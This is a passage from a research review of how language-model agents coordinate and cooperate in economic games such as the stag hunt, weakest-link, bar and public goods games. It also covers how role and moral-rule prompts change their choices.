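Telling the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam, and that its partner was a person from the same place, helped more. On the Nottingham coordination questions, this culture prompt raised the Llama models' score from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31. But models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. When GPT-oss-120B's answers to the Nottingham questions were mixed with people's, agreement was 0.87 lower than among people alone. The culture prompt reduced that loss to 0.49, and on the Amsterdam questions from 0.54 to 0.09.

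Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with partly conflicting interests, in which two players see a board with several discs. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. They paired GPT-oss's choices with students' recorded choices. The model and a student earned about 61 points between them, compared with 51 for two students. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player, a rule people also find natural, earned more with a student than the model did, scoring 66 or 76 points depending on which side it played.

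### More options and larger teams

Adding options did not make matching noticeably harder for pairs of models, although it makes a match by chance less likely. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games with two to ten options. The agents could not communicate. Each was prompted to maximise its own reward and told that the other players ran on the same model.

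The researchers scored each pair from −1, for the worst possible joint payoff, to 1, for the best. A score of 0 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule, or to the worst such equilibrium if there are several. A pair can therefore score 0 while coordinating poorly. In a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, each player in this equilibrium chooses its own favourite event with probability two-thirds. On average, the players meet only four times out of nine and earn 1.33 points between them, compared with 3 if they always met.

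Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven scored kinds of game. Its average score was 0.89 with two options and 0.97 with ten. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four of the seven. The other eleven models, all open-weight with at most 14 billion parameters, usually achieved only part of the possible gain, and the larger ones were not consistently better.

Players can match less often as the number of options grows, even if their score stays the same. In a simple matching game, a score of 0.5 means that players match 75 percent of the time with two options but only 55 percent with ten. The rates differ because random choices match 50 percent of the time with two options and 10 percent with ten. A model with scores close to 1, such as Gemini, matches nearly every time in both cases.

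Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination. This works only if the two players see different orders, because two copies of a model that always pick the first option on the same list will match every time, however often the list is rotated.

Models did much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. In the team version of the coordination game, both teams earned more when similar shares of their members chose each option. With two options, the best models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored 0.13, and most others scored below zero. With three options, Gemma's score fell to −0.12. Models did better when each team only needed a set number of members to choose a particular action. Every model scored above zero in that game with two options, but the best score fell from 0.59 with two options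 to 0.24 with three.

Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that extra options matter more in teams because each agent has to consider how its teammates might split among them. A team of three can split in four ways between two options and in ten ways among three. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate team size. The team games had different rules from the two-player games, and the researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna to save money. Those two models coordinated best in pairs, and the results do not show whether they would also have struggled in teams.

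### Conventions that spread through a population

Larger groups can also coordinate by gradually building a convention through many separate meetings. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of 24 to 200. In each meeting, both agents chose a name from a shared list. They were rewarded if they matched and penalised if they did not. Agents had a record of only their own recent meetings and no indication that they belonged to a larger population, but one name eventually became the convention. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn it.

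The agents were copies of one model, so they may have agreed only because they already preferred the same names. The results on focal points make this a serious possibility, since related models often agree even when nobody asks them to coordinate. However, Ashery and colleagues report that populations sometimes consistently favoured one name even when individual agents showed no initial preference for it.

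That reply rules out a shared first choice, but the agents could still share a way of reacting to experience. Suppose they all begin by choosing between two names, A and B, with equal probability, but switch to A slightly more readily than to B after a mismatch. The first round would show no preference, yet population after population would drift towards A. Interaction would turn a slight tendency into a universal rule, but the choice of rule would come from the model's training rather than from anything that happened in the population.

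Experimenters could separate the two explanations by giving each agent its own code for the names. One agent's A might be another agent's K, with a program translating between them. A shared bias toward the letter A would then not help the agents match. If a convention still formed, the agents must have built it from their past successes and failures.

### Relying on others in the stag hunt

Matching games carry little risk because no option requires an agent to give up more than another, but in a stag hunt, an agent that tries for the best outcome loses out if too few others join in. Seven models took that risk in Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), *Be Careful Who You Trust*, even when much of the information they received was false.

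In the main version of the game, five copies of a model each chose to hunt stag or hare, and the stag hunt succeeded if at least three joined it. Joining paid 4 points if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hunting hare always paid 2. A player who cares only about points should join if it thinks each of the other four is at least 39 percent likely to do so. This condition is easier to meet than in a game where everyone must join. The prompt also told agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so their willingness to join doesn't show how they would behave without that instruction.

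Agents chose in a fixed order, and each could read the earlier agents' reported choices and reasons. A program reversed the choices of one to four agents without the other agents knowing. If one of these agents chose stag, the program recorded hare, had the model write a reason for hunting hare, and calculated the payoffs from the reversed choice.

The hunt succeeded in 97 percent of rounds with one corrupted agent, but in only 12 percent with four. Most of this drop was a direct result of the program reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of the choices, only two hunters remain and the hunt has to fail. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the hunt would have succeeded based on the agents' original choices. This rate fell only from 97 to 78 percent.

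The agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports said stag than when none did. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the reports independently of everything else. They ran no five-agent games without corruption, so the 97 percent figure includes the effect of one corrupted agent.

By persisting with the hunt, the honest agents earned less than the 2 points a round they would have earned by always hunting hare. In groups of five, they averaged 1.70 points a round with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four. Games lasted at most four rounds, which left little time to learn that the hunt kept failing. Still, the result shows that a high rate of cooperative choices is not enough to call a group well coordinated, because an agent gains nothing for itself or the others by relying on them despite evidence that they will not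 cooperate.

### Relying on everyone in the weakest-link game

The weakest-link game is less forgiving than this stag hunt, because a single low effort holds back the whole group. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play it for ten rounds with effort levels from 0 to 5. Each agent earned

payoffᵢ = 3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

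If everyone chooses 5, each earns 5 points. Starting from a common lower level, an agent that raises its effort by one step gives up 2 points and gets back 3 only if all four others do the same, so it needs to be 67 percent sure that they all will. If the others decide independently, each of them has to be about 90 percent likely to raise its effort.

Before acting, each agent wrote a private plan and then announced an effort level to the group. The announcement was not binding. The prompt told agents to maximise their own payout, which in this game does not conflict with the group's interest in high effort.

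Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 earned the maximum of 5 points in every round, and every agent did what it had announced. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 points and groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. Large groups of students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments also ended up near the bottom, but they could not talk to one another. Shi and colleagues did not run a version without announcements, so it is unclear how much the announcements helped Claude.

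Honest announcements were not enough to bring groups to high effort. GPT-5.2 agents acted differently from what they had announced 57 percent of the time in the first round and 11 percent in the last, but their average payoff rose only from 0.38 to 0.64. Low effort is also an equilibrium, so honesty alone gives no agent a reason to raise its effort.

Claude's perfect record also depended on its partners. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents, the GPT agent averaged 3.79 points if it announced first and 4.76 if it announced last, and the Claude agents earned almost the same. With two GPT agents and three Claude agents, every agent's average dropped to around half a point. A model can therefore reach the best outcome with copies of itself and still fail to bring a mixed group to it.

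### When agents must avoid choosing alike

Some coordination games reward players for making different choices. The best-known example is the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. If everyone makes the same prediction, it turns out wrong, because they all go when they expect a quiet night and all stay home when they expect a crowd. The same problem arises when agents share a power supply or a computer network with limited capacity.

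Copies of one model are at a disadvantage here. If two copies receive identical prompts and each independently chooses the first of two options with probability *p*, they match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Each copy's probability of choosing the first option, % | Copies match, % | Copies differ, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 58 | 42 |
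| 90 | 82 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Any shared leaning makes models more likely to choose the same option, which is a problem when they need to choose different ones. Better reasoning does not solve this, because two copies that reach the same answer will both act on it. Unless something distinguishes them, the best they can do is choose at random, and they will still make the same choice half the time.

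Except for GPT-5.6 Luna's results, the one-round games in Sinishaw and colleagues' study fit this account. When players had to choose differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, although they did well at matching. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies with identical prompts could do little better than 0, so something must have distinguished Luna's copies. The researchers ran the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a player number would be enough if both copies follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any such cue, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score suggests that there was one and that weaker models did not use it.

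Repeated play did not help agents coordinate much in Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In the main comparison, four agents decided in each round whether to go to a bar with room for two, and they could see how crowded it had been in earlier rounds. Groups of small models such as Claude 3 Haiku overcrowded the bar in 53.8 percent of rounds, and groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5 percent. If each agent had tossed a coin, the bar would have been overcrowded in 31.25 percent of rounds.

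The coin toss is a demanding standard for these agents because the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying at home when the bar was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. If the other three toss coins, going is the right choice half the time and staying at home only an eighth of the time, so a selfish agent should always go. In the equilibrium where all four follow the same rule, each goes about 65 percent of the time and the bar is overcrowded in about 57 percent of rounds. The small models came close to the 57 percent figure, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson also caution that the two sets of groups may have differed in their personas and in how the researchers added randomness.

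Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning read the same attendance record and move together, but their own figures suggest that the agents simply went to the bar too often. In groups of three agents with the same persona and room for only one at the bar, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Optimistic agents overcrowded the bar in 89 percent of rounds, and agents who believed that patterns repeat did so in 81 percent. Even agents whose persona was to do the opposite of most people overcrowded it in 70 percent.

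Cautious agents overcrowded the bar in only 25 percent of rounds, about as often as if each had gone at random a third of the time. But an empty bar is also a failure. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents from all the experiments into three groups by behaviour. The most cautious group went in 20 percent of rounds, and its members' longest waits between successful visits averaged 73.5 rounds.

Shi and colleagues also tested the three models from their weakest-link experiment in a bar game, so the two games can be compared directly. Five agents announced their plans and then decided whether to go. Those who went earned 10 points each if at most two went, but lost 5 each if three or more did. Those who stayed at home earned nothing. A group does best when exactly two go, for an average of 4 points per agent. The mixed-group averages below combine the two models' reported payoffs.

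| Group of five | Weakest-link game, average payoff (best possible 5) | Bar game, average payoff (best possible 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 Llama 4 Maverick | 2.44 | 0.01 |
| 5 GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| 3 Claude, 2 Llama | 2.54 | 2.76 |
| 2 Claude, 3 Llama | 3.03 | 2.81 |

The Claude agents coordinated perfectly when they all had to make the same choice, but poorly when some had to go to the bar and others had to stay home. Five agents who ignored the announcements and each went with probability 1/4 would have averaged about 1.5 points, twice as much as Claude. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, which avoided overcrowding but left the bar empty.

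Groups that mixed Claude and Llama did far better in the bar game than groups of either model alone, because the models fell into different roles, but the benefits were very unequal. When two Claude agents played with three Llama agents, the Claude agents earned 7.00 points each and the Llama agents 0.02. With three Claude agents and two Llama agents, the roles reversed, and the Llama agents earned 6.95 each while the Claude agents scored slightly below zero. The paper's text describes payoff gaps in this game as minimal, but its full results include gaps of more than 8 points. Mixing models does not reliably help, since groups that combined Claude with GPT-5.2 averaged less than 1 point.

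Giving every copy the same instruction to be considerate would not solve the bar problem. If all five agents stay at home to leave room for the others, nobody benefits from the space. The agents need either an instruction that treats them differently, such as a rota or a player number, or one that tells each to go at random with a suitable probability.

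## Which prompts make models more prosocial, and what do they change?

Role descriptions and stated objectives usually shift a model's choices in the intended direction. They are better at changing how much a model gives than at making it respond sensibly to its partners. Some prompts also supply a fact or calculation the model lacked, so a rise in cooperation does not prove that the model now gives more weight to others' interests.

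### Five things a prompt can change

A prosocial prompt can change a model's role, objective, moral rule, way of reasoning, or beliefs about the other players. The table shows what a model would do in the four-player, 20-point public goods game if it followed each kind of prompt exactly.

| What the prompt changes | Example | Effect in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a selfless philanthropist" | Unclear, because it depends on what the model associates with the role |
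| Objective | Care only about the players' total payoff | Contribute everything, since each point returns 1.6 to the group |
| Moral rule | Do what would be best if everyone did it | Contribute everything, since 32 points each is better than 20 |
| Way of reasoning | Predict the others' moves before choosing | None, unless the model's goal already favours contributing |
| Beliefs about others | The other players will contribute | None for a selfish player, but a conditional cooperator gives more |

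The philanthropist is one of the roles that Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. They also describe an experiment in which the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 different objectives. In one choice, the model could take 600 units and leave its partner 300, or take 500 and leave its partner 700. A model told to care only about the total should take the second option, and one told to care only about itself should take the first. Horton's prompts had the expected effects in newer versions of GPT-3 and no effect in older ones.

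Phelps and Russell cite Lorè and Heydari as an example of changing a model's beliefs about others. Lorè and Heydari changed the story around a game but not the model's character or goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at close to the maximum rate when the story was about two friends seeking a compromise, and at close to the minimum in three stories about work or business. Akata and colleagues changed the model's reasoning, using a prompt that had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

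The objective and the moral rule lead to the same choice in this public goods game, but they can conflict in a stag hunt. If the partner is certain to choose low effort, a player who cares equally about both payoffs should also choose low effort, but a player who follows the rule of doing what would be best if everyone did it still chooses high effort.

### What a role description does to GPT-3.5

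Phelps and Russell published their first results in *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023). GPT-3.5 played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in an altruistic, selfish, competitive, mixed-motive or neutral role, with three wordings of each role. Its partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with either cooperation or defection and then copying GPT-3.5's previous move. Phelps and Russell ran each combination of wording and partner in 30 separate conversations.

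| Role | Partner always cooperates, % cooperating | Tit-for-tat, cooperates first | Tit-for-tat, defects first | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 88 | 87 | 91 | 92 |
| Neutral | 59 | 57 | 47 | 49 |
| Mixed | 39 | 39 | 65 | 65 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 30 | 29 |
| Competitive | 0 | 0 | 28 | 29 |

Agents given altruistic roles cooperated far more than those given selfish roles, but the selfish agents did not maximise their own earnings. They cooperated in 29 percent of rounds with a program that always defects, which could only lose them money. They almost never cooperated with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating, although cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last would have earned them more than defecting throughout, whatever the exact payoffs. Agents given mixed roles also cooperated more with defectors than with cooperators.

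With one neutral wording, the model reciprocated sensibly, cooperating 93 percent of the time with the constant cooperator and 32 percent of the time with the constant defector. With the other two neutral wordings, it cooperated slightly more with the defector than with the cooperator. Whether the model reciprocated therefore depended on the wording of a sentence that was not meant to influence cooperation.

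The 2025 journal version reported a much larger experiment, which replaced the mixed role with a cooperative one and added the dictator game. Phelps and Russell combined each of 15 role descriptions with 30 random variations in how the game was presented, such as the order of the options, their labels and the use of capital letters. Each of the 450 combinations, which they called participants, played three times against each of four partners, on three versions of GPT-3.5 and at two randomness settings. Of the 32,400 planned prisoner's dilemma games, 29,146 produced usable results. The model sometimes refused to play or gave an invalid answer, which ruled out about 15 percent of games for the neutral roles but only 4 percent for the cooperative roles.

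| Role | Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | Dictator game, % given away |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 44 |
| Cooperative | 62 | 38 |
| Neutral | 56 | 18 |
| Selfish | 41 | 5 |
| Competitive | 34 | 3 |

The roles rank in the same order in both games, but their effects differ in size. In the prisoner's dilemma, the altruistic role raised cooperation by 11 percentage points over the neutral one, while the competitive role lowered it by 22. GPT-3.5 already cooperated more than half the time, which left less room to raise cooperation than to lower it. In the dictator game, where the model gave little under the neutral roles, the altruistic and cooperative roles more than doubled giving.

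The gap between altruistic and selfish roles in the prisoner's dilemma was also much smaller, at 26 points compared with 75 in the preprint. The main reason is more likely to be changes to the experiment, including the random presentation, than a newer model. OpenAI released two of the three model versions in the journal study after the preprint appeared in May 2023, but behaviour also changed in the third, older version. Its selfish roles cooperated more with cooperators than with defectors, the opposite of the pattern in the preprint.

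The way a role was presented affected cooperation. In the study's statistical model, a difference of one standard deviation between participants with the same kind of role changed the odds of cooperating by a factor of about 2.7. By comparison, in the reference condition, where the tit-for-tat partner opened by defecting, an altruistic role raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 and a selfish role roughly halved them. Testing a single wording in a single format could therefore have given a very misleading picture of a role's effect.

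The game rules in the prompts also included competing instructions: the object was "to earn as much money as possible", but the model was then told to make decisions consistent with its role. The results therefore measure how far a role can move a model away from a stated selfish goal when the model is explicitly instructed to follow that role. A role mentioned only in passing might have less effect.

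### Which predictions held

Phelps and Russell had made ten predictions. Three held, four held in part and three failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Every role differs from the neutral one | Partly held: cooperative roles played the prisoner's dilemma much like neutral ones |
| 2. Altruistic roles cooperate most | Partly held: they did not give significantly more than cooperative roles in the dictator game |
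| 3. Cooperative roles cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones | Held |
| 4. Cooperation is higher in the repeated game than in the one-shot game | Held |
| 5. All three versions of GPT-3.5 behave alike | Failed |
| 6. Altruistic roles cooperate a lot with every partner | Partly held: only in the newest version |
| 7. Selfish roles cooperate as little as possible with every partner | Failed |
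| 8. Cooperative roles cooperate more with partners that open by cooperating | Held |
| 9. Cooperative roles cooperate more with tit-for-tat than with a constant defector | Failed |
| 10. Competitive roles cooperate little, but more than selfish ones | Partly held: they cooperated less than selfish ones |

The fourth result is weaker evidence than it seems because it mixes the effect of repetition with differences between the games. The one-shot game was the dictator game, in which an equal split counts as 50 percent, whereas a fair player in the prisoner's dilemma can score 100 percent. The repeated game, unlike the dictator game, also gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

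The ninth prediction is the most important failure because it tests whether a model in a cooperative role can recognise a partner worth cooperating with. A tit-for-tat partner that opens by defecting will cooperate as soon as the model does. Phelps and Russell expected about 50 percent cooperation with that partner and 17 percent with one that always defects. But in all three versions, the cooperative roles' odds of cooperating were only about 10 percent higher with tit-for-tat, a difference that was not statistically significant. When tit-for-tat opened by cooperating, the odds were 3.6 to 6.8 times as high as with the constant defector, so the model responded strongly to the partner's opening move and very little to its willingness to reciprocate.

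With the study's payoffs, a player who cooperates in all six rounds earns 25 points against the tit-for-tat partner that opens by defecting and 0 against the partner that always defects. A player who always defects earns 18 against either. A role that makes a model cooperate at the same rate with both partners will therefore make it earn fewer points than it could against at least one of them.

The newest of the three versions followed the altruistic description more literally, cooperating at least 75 percent of the time even with partners who defected. Phelps and Russell interpret this as a better understanding of altruism, which is reasonable for a model told to be selfless. It is less clearly an improvement for a developer who wants a group of agents to keep cooperating, because unconditional generosity gives partners no reason to cooperate in return.

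### The games they planned

The 2023 preprint described a wider programme that would include the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games. A revised preprint, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), added the dictator game, proposed studying GPT-4 next and suggested that chatbots could mediate public goods negotiations. The journal article still tested only GPT-3.5 and left public goods games for future work. Its role descriptions deliberately omit payoffs so that researchers can reuse them unchanged in other dilemmas.

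Other researchers have since tested language models in the remaining games, but with their own prompts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a public goods game without any stated goal, and later work compares personas across several games. None of these studies puts Phelps and Russell's 15 descriptions into a public goods game with several partners, although their design makes this possible. Their two-player results suggest that models may struggle in such a game, since a model that cannot distinguish one reciprocating partner from one defector has a harder task when it sees a mixture of both.

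### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a greedy, fair or selfless role in the ultimatum game. One agent, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. In this version, a rejection led to another offer, for up to five rounds, and both agents got nothing if they never agreed. The study calls the roles "prosocial beliefs", but they are roles because they describe the agent's own personality, not its beliefs about others.

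The team tested all nine pairings of roles with each of five ways of reasoning on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran ten games in each setting, for a total of 2,700. Agents had to label each offer with a strategy, such as proposing "greedily" or "generously", and the researchers compared the amounts offered with what they would expect from people of each type.

| Role | Expected share for the proposer, % | Expected share for the responder, % | Opening offers with a label that fits the role |
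|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70 or more | 60 or more | 896 of 899 |
| Fair | 50 | 50 | 848 of 900 |
| Selfless | 30 or less | 40 or less | 740 of 899 |

The agents nearly always chose a strategy that fitted their role, but greedy and selfless agents behaved less extremely than expected. Greedy proposers, for instance, ended up with 60 to 64 percent on average. This conclusion comes from a corrected analysis that Yadav and colleagues issued in October 2026, after finding that the original included combinations of role and strategy that never occurred.

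Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative holds back extreme behaviour. They did not compare trained models with untrained ones, and bargaining could also explain the final shares. A greedy proposer who wants 70 percent and a greedy responder who wants 60 cannot both succeed. Since both get nothing if they fail to agree, a greedy agent should compromise, and pairs of greedy agents did agree in 93.7 percent of games. But bargaining cannot explain why greedy proposers' opening offers also missed their target by more than fair proposers' did.

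Pairs of fair agents always agreed, almost always on the first offer, but every pairing with a selfless proposer agreed less often than two greedy agents did. A prompt to be fair gives agents a common target, but a prompt to be selfless can create a new conflict. For example, a selfless proposer may try to give away 70 percent when a selfless responder wants no more than 40. The same problem arises in Battle of the Sexes when both players defer to each other's taste.

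The study's abstract recommends theory-of-mind reasoning, in which an agent states its own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on roles. Such reasoning brought proposers closer to the expected offers than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but proposers not prompted to reason improved by about as much. Most differences between ways of reasoning disappeared when the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for similarities between repeated games, while the effects of roles largely remained.

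### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

The best-known moral-rule prompt comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource that grows back. The agents can talk to one another, and each decides every month how much to take. Only the largest and most powerful models ever made the resource last, and the best of them did so in less than 54 percent of simulations. Communication between the agents was key to success.

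Slight overuse can exhaust a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 11 tonnes instead, the stock regrows to only 90 tonnes, then 70, then 30, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. Each agent ends up with 39 tonnes, compared with 120 over a year at the sustainable rate. A group can therefore collapse because of a small error in calculating the sustainable catch, as well as through greed.

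Piatti and colleagues proposed a remedy based on universalisation, the idea that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which revisits their simulation, agents may fail because they cannot predict the long-term effects of their harvests, and universalisation is supposed to solve this. The prompt tells each agent that the shared resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a specific amount, instead of asking the agent what would happen.

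That sentence gives each agent an equal share of the sustainable total, so the agents don't have to predict how the resource will grow or work out the share themselves. The limit changes with the stock. In the example above, it is 10 tonnes each when the lake holds 100 tonnes and 6 when it holds 60. All five agents also get the same number to aim at, which helps them coordinate even if none of them cares about the others. The sentence contains no moral language and no instruction to take less.

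An improvement with this prompt is therefore good evidence that agents can act on a sustainable limit when they know it, but weak evidence that moral reasoning made them more prosocial. Two further prompts would help separate these explanations. One would state how much the lake can replace each month without mentioning what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The other would ask "What if everybody did this?" and leave the agents to calculate the answer. If the first worked as well as the original and the second did not, the original prompt would have helped by supplying the arithmetic. The opposite result would favour the moral explanation.

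Universalisation also suits some games better than others. It favours contributing in the public goods game and the highest effort in the weakest-link game, because the best outcome in both comes from everyone making the same choice. It doesn't help in the bar game, where agents do badly if they all make the same choice, unless they universalise a more complicated rule, such as taking turns.

The 54 percent figure comes from 2024 models and is weak evidence about current ones. In the target game of Huynh and colleagues, several commercial models from 2026 contributed about an equal share without any moral prompt, so newer models may need less help finding a sustainable amount in GovSim. But agents in that game were told the target, while agents in GovSim must work out the limit themselves. Some later work with GovSim studies rules that agents make together instead of prompts, including *Can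 Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which examines self-governance in the same kind of commons.

### Planned research on shared rules

The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) announces a research project that will study moral reasoning more broadly. Its leaders are Sydney Levine, a New York University psychologist who has studied universalisation in people, and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and New York University, who studies the evolution of human cooperation. The announcement cites Levine's finding that even young children make judgments consistent with the logic of "What if everybody did that?"

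The project aims to measure how reliably current AI agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which incentives, norms and institutions from human societies help populations of agents cooperate. The researchers plan to use larger and more lifelike simulations than much earlier work did. This work is still planned, so it provides no evidence yet that universalisation makes agents cooperate.

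The first aim addresses a basic weakness of moral-rule prompts, that a model may not apply the rule consistently. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgment in 0 to 22 percent of cases when the same considerations were reordered. An agent with that weakness could take a sustainable share one month and too much the next because the prompt listed the facts in a different order.

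Levine and Muthukrishna will also study collusion, in which agents cooperate with one another at the expense of outsiders. Universalisation does not prevent this by itself, because its result depends on who counts as "everyone". Five fishing agents will protect the lake if they consider what would happen if they all took more fish, but five sellers who consider all raising their prices may conclude that they should, since the customers who would pay more are not among the five. They therefore plan to assess whether the norms that agents settle on meet explicit standards of fairness, as well as whether the agents keep to those norms.

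## Does a prompt that works in one game work in another?

A prompt that makes a model more generous in one game often changes its choices in another, but the change does not always help the group. This is partly because caring about others is enough to solve a public goods game, while players in a coordination game must also guess what the others will do. Few experiments have tested the same prompt in both kinds of game, and those that have used models that are now old.

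### What concern for others can solve

We can use the payoff formulas to calculate how far even a perfectly effective prosocial prompt could carry over, though this calculation does not come from a published study. Suppose a prompt makes an agent value each point that another player earns as much as *a* points of its own. A selfish agent has *a* = 0, and an agent that values everyone's points equally has *a* = 1.

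In a public goods game with *N* players and an MPCR of *m*, contributing a point costs the agent 1 − *m* and gives *m* to each of the other *N* − 1 players. Contributing is therefore best when

*a* × (*N* − 1) × *m* > 1 − *m*, which simplifies to *a* > (1 − *m*) / ((*N* − 1) × *m*).

With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, *a* has to exceed 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, whatever the agent expects the others to do.

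The weight an agent must place on the other players' payoffs before it contributes depends on group size. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the required weight rises from 0.25 with two players to 0.57 with eight. A prompt could therefore stop working in a larger group even though the agent cares about the others as much as before. If the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) stays at 0.4 instead, the required weight falls as the group grows, reaching 0.21 with eight players.

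Concern for others does less in a stag hunt. Take a version that pays each player 4 if both hunt stag, 0 to a player who hunts stag alone, and 3 to anyone who hunts hare. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. By choosing stag over hare, the agent changes its own expected payoff by 4*p* − 3 and its partner's by 4*p*. Hunting stag is best when

4*p* − 3 + 4*ap* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > 3 / (4 + 4*a*).

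To hunt stag, a selfish agent needs to be 75 percent confident that its partner will too, while an agent that values both payoffs equally needs to be only 37.5 percent confident. But if each agent expects the other to hunt hare, both will hunt hare however much they value the other's payoff, because hunting stag alone helps neither of them.

In the weakest-link game, each player earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own effort. Every common effort level remains an equilibrium whatever *a* is, because raising effort alone helps nobody and lowering it alone hurts everyone. Concern for others does make high effort more worth the risk. In a group of fifteen with two effort levels, high effort is worthwhile for a selfish agent if each of the others chooses it with a probability of at least about 95 percent. For an agent with *a* = 1, that threshold falls to about 78 percent.

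In Battle of the Sexes, each joint outing pays one player 2 and the other 1, so an agent with *a* = 1 values both outings at 3. Two such agents no longer disagree about which event is better, but they still have to pick the same one.

A prompt that only makes agents care more about others can solve the public goods game, but in the stag hunt and the weakest-link game it just makes success easier. To do more in those two games, it would have to change what agents expect of one another or give them a common rule for choosing.

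### One persona in several games

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same two personas, "cooperative" and "selfish", in the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. They tested four models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, in five languages. Each game lasted ten rounds, and they ran every configuration ten times.

The personas affected play in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defection was common overall, selfish agents exploited cooperative ones, and when two selfish agents played each other, both did badly. In Battle of the Sexes, agents tended to coordinate, but coordination dropped sharply when the persona was selfish.

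Self-interest alone does not explain that drop. In this version, a player gets 10 points for meeting at its favourite event, 7 for meeting at its partner's, and nothing if they go to different events. An agent that cares only about its own points should give way to a stubborn partner, because 7 is better than 0. The models may have taken "selfish" to mean insisting on their favourite event, in which case the persona carried over as a style of play rather than as the goal of earning more points for themselves.

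Every agent had one of the two personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the cooperative persona helped or the selfish one did harm. The model also mattered in Battle of the Sexes. Averaged over the personas, Claude agents coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, while Llama agents still mostly failed to coordinate. Language had no consistent effect across games either. Agents coordinated best in French in Battle of the Sexes, but French was among the languages with poor results in the prisoner's dilemma.

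*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* later uses the same two personas in a three-player public goods game. The selfish persona nearly eliminated contributions, but the cooperative persona had less predictable effects. With it, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both. Selfish agents soon all made the same choice, but cooperative agents were often still divided late in the game.

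In these two studies, the selfish persona changes behaviour more reliably than the cooperative one. This may be due to the public goods game as much as the prompts, because a selfish agent has a dominant strategy there, while an agent told to be cooperative may still wait to see whether others contribute. The studies also used partly different models, so this is not a controlled comparison.

An older experiment used one cooperative role in a wider range of games. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) had groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents play eight games, including a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.2 and a version of the bar game. The table converts the public goods scores into contributions. The bar game score, out of 100, is higher when attendance is closer to the bar's capacity.

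| Role | Public goods, % of endowment contributed | Bar game, score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 73.3 |
| Cooperative | 68 | 74.2 |
| Selfish | 63 | 63.3 |
| None, range over five runs | 54 to 75 | 66.7 to 73.3 |

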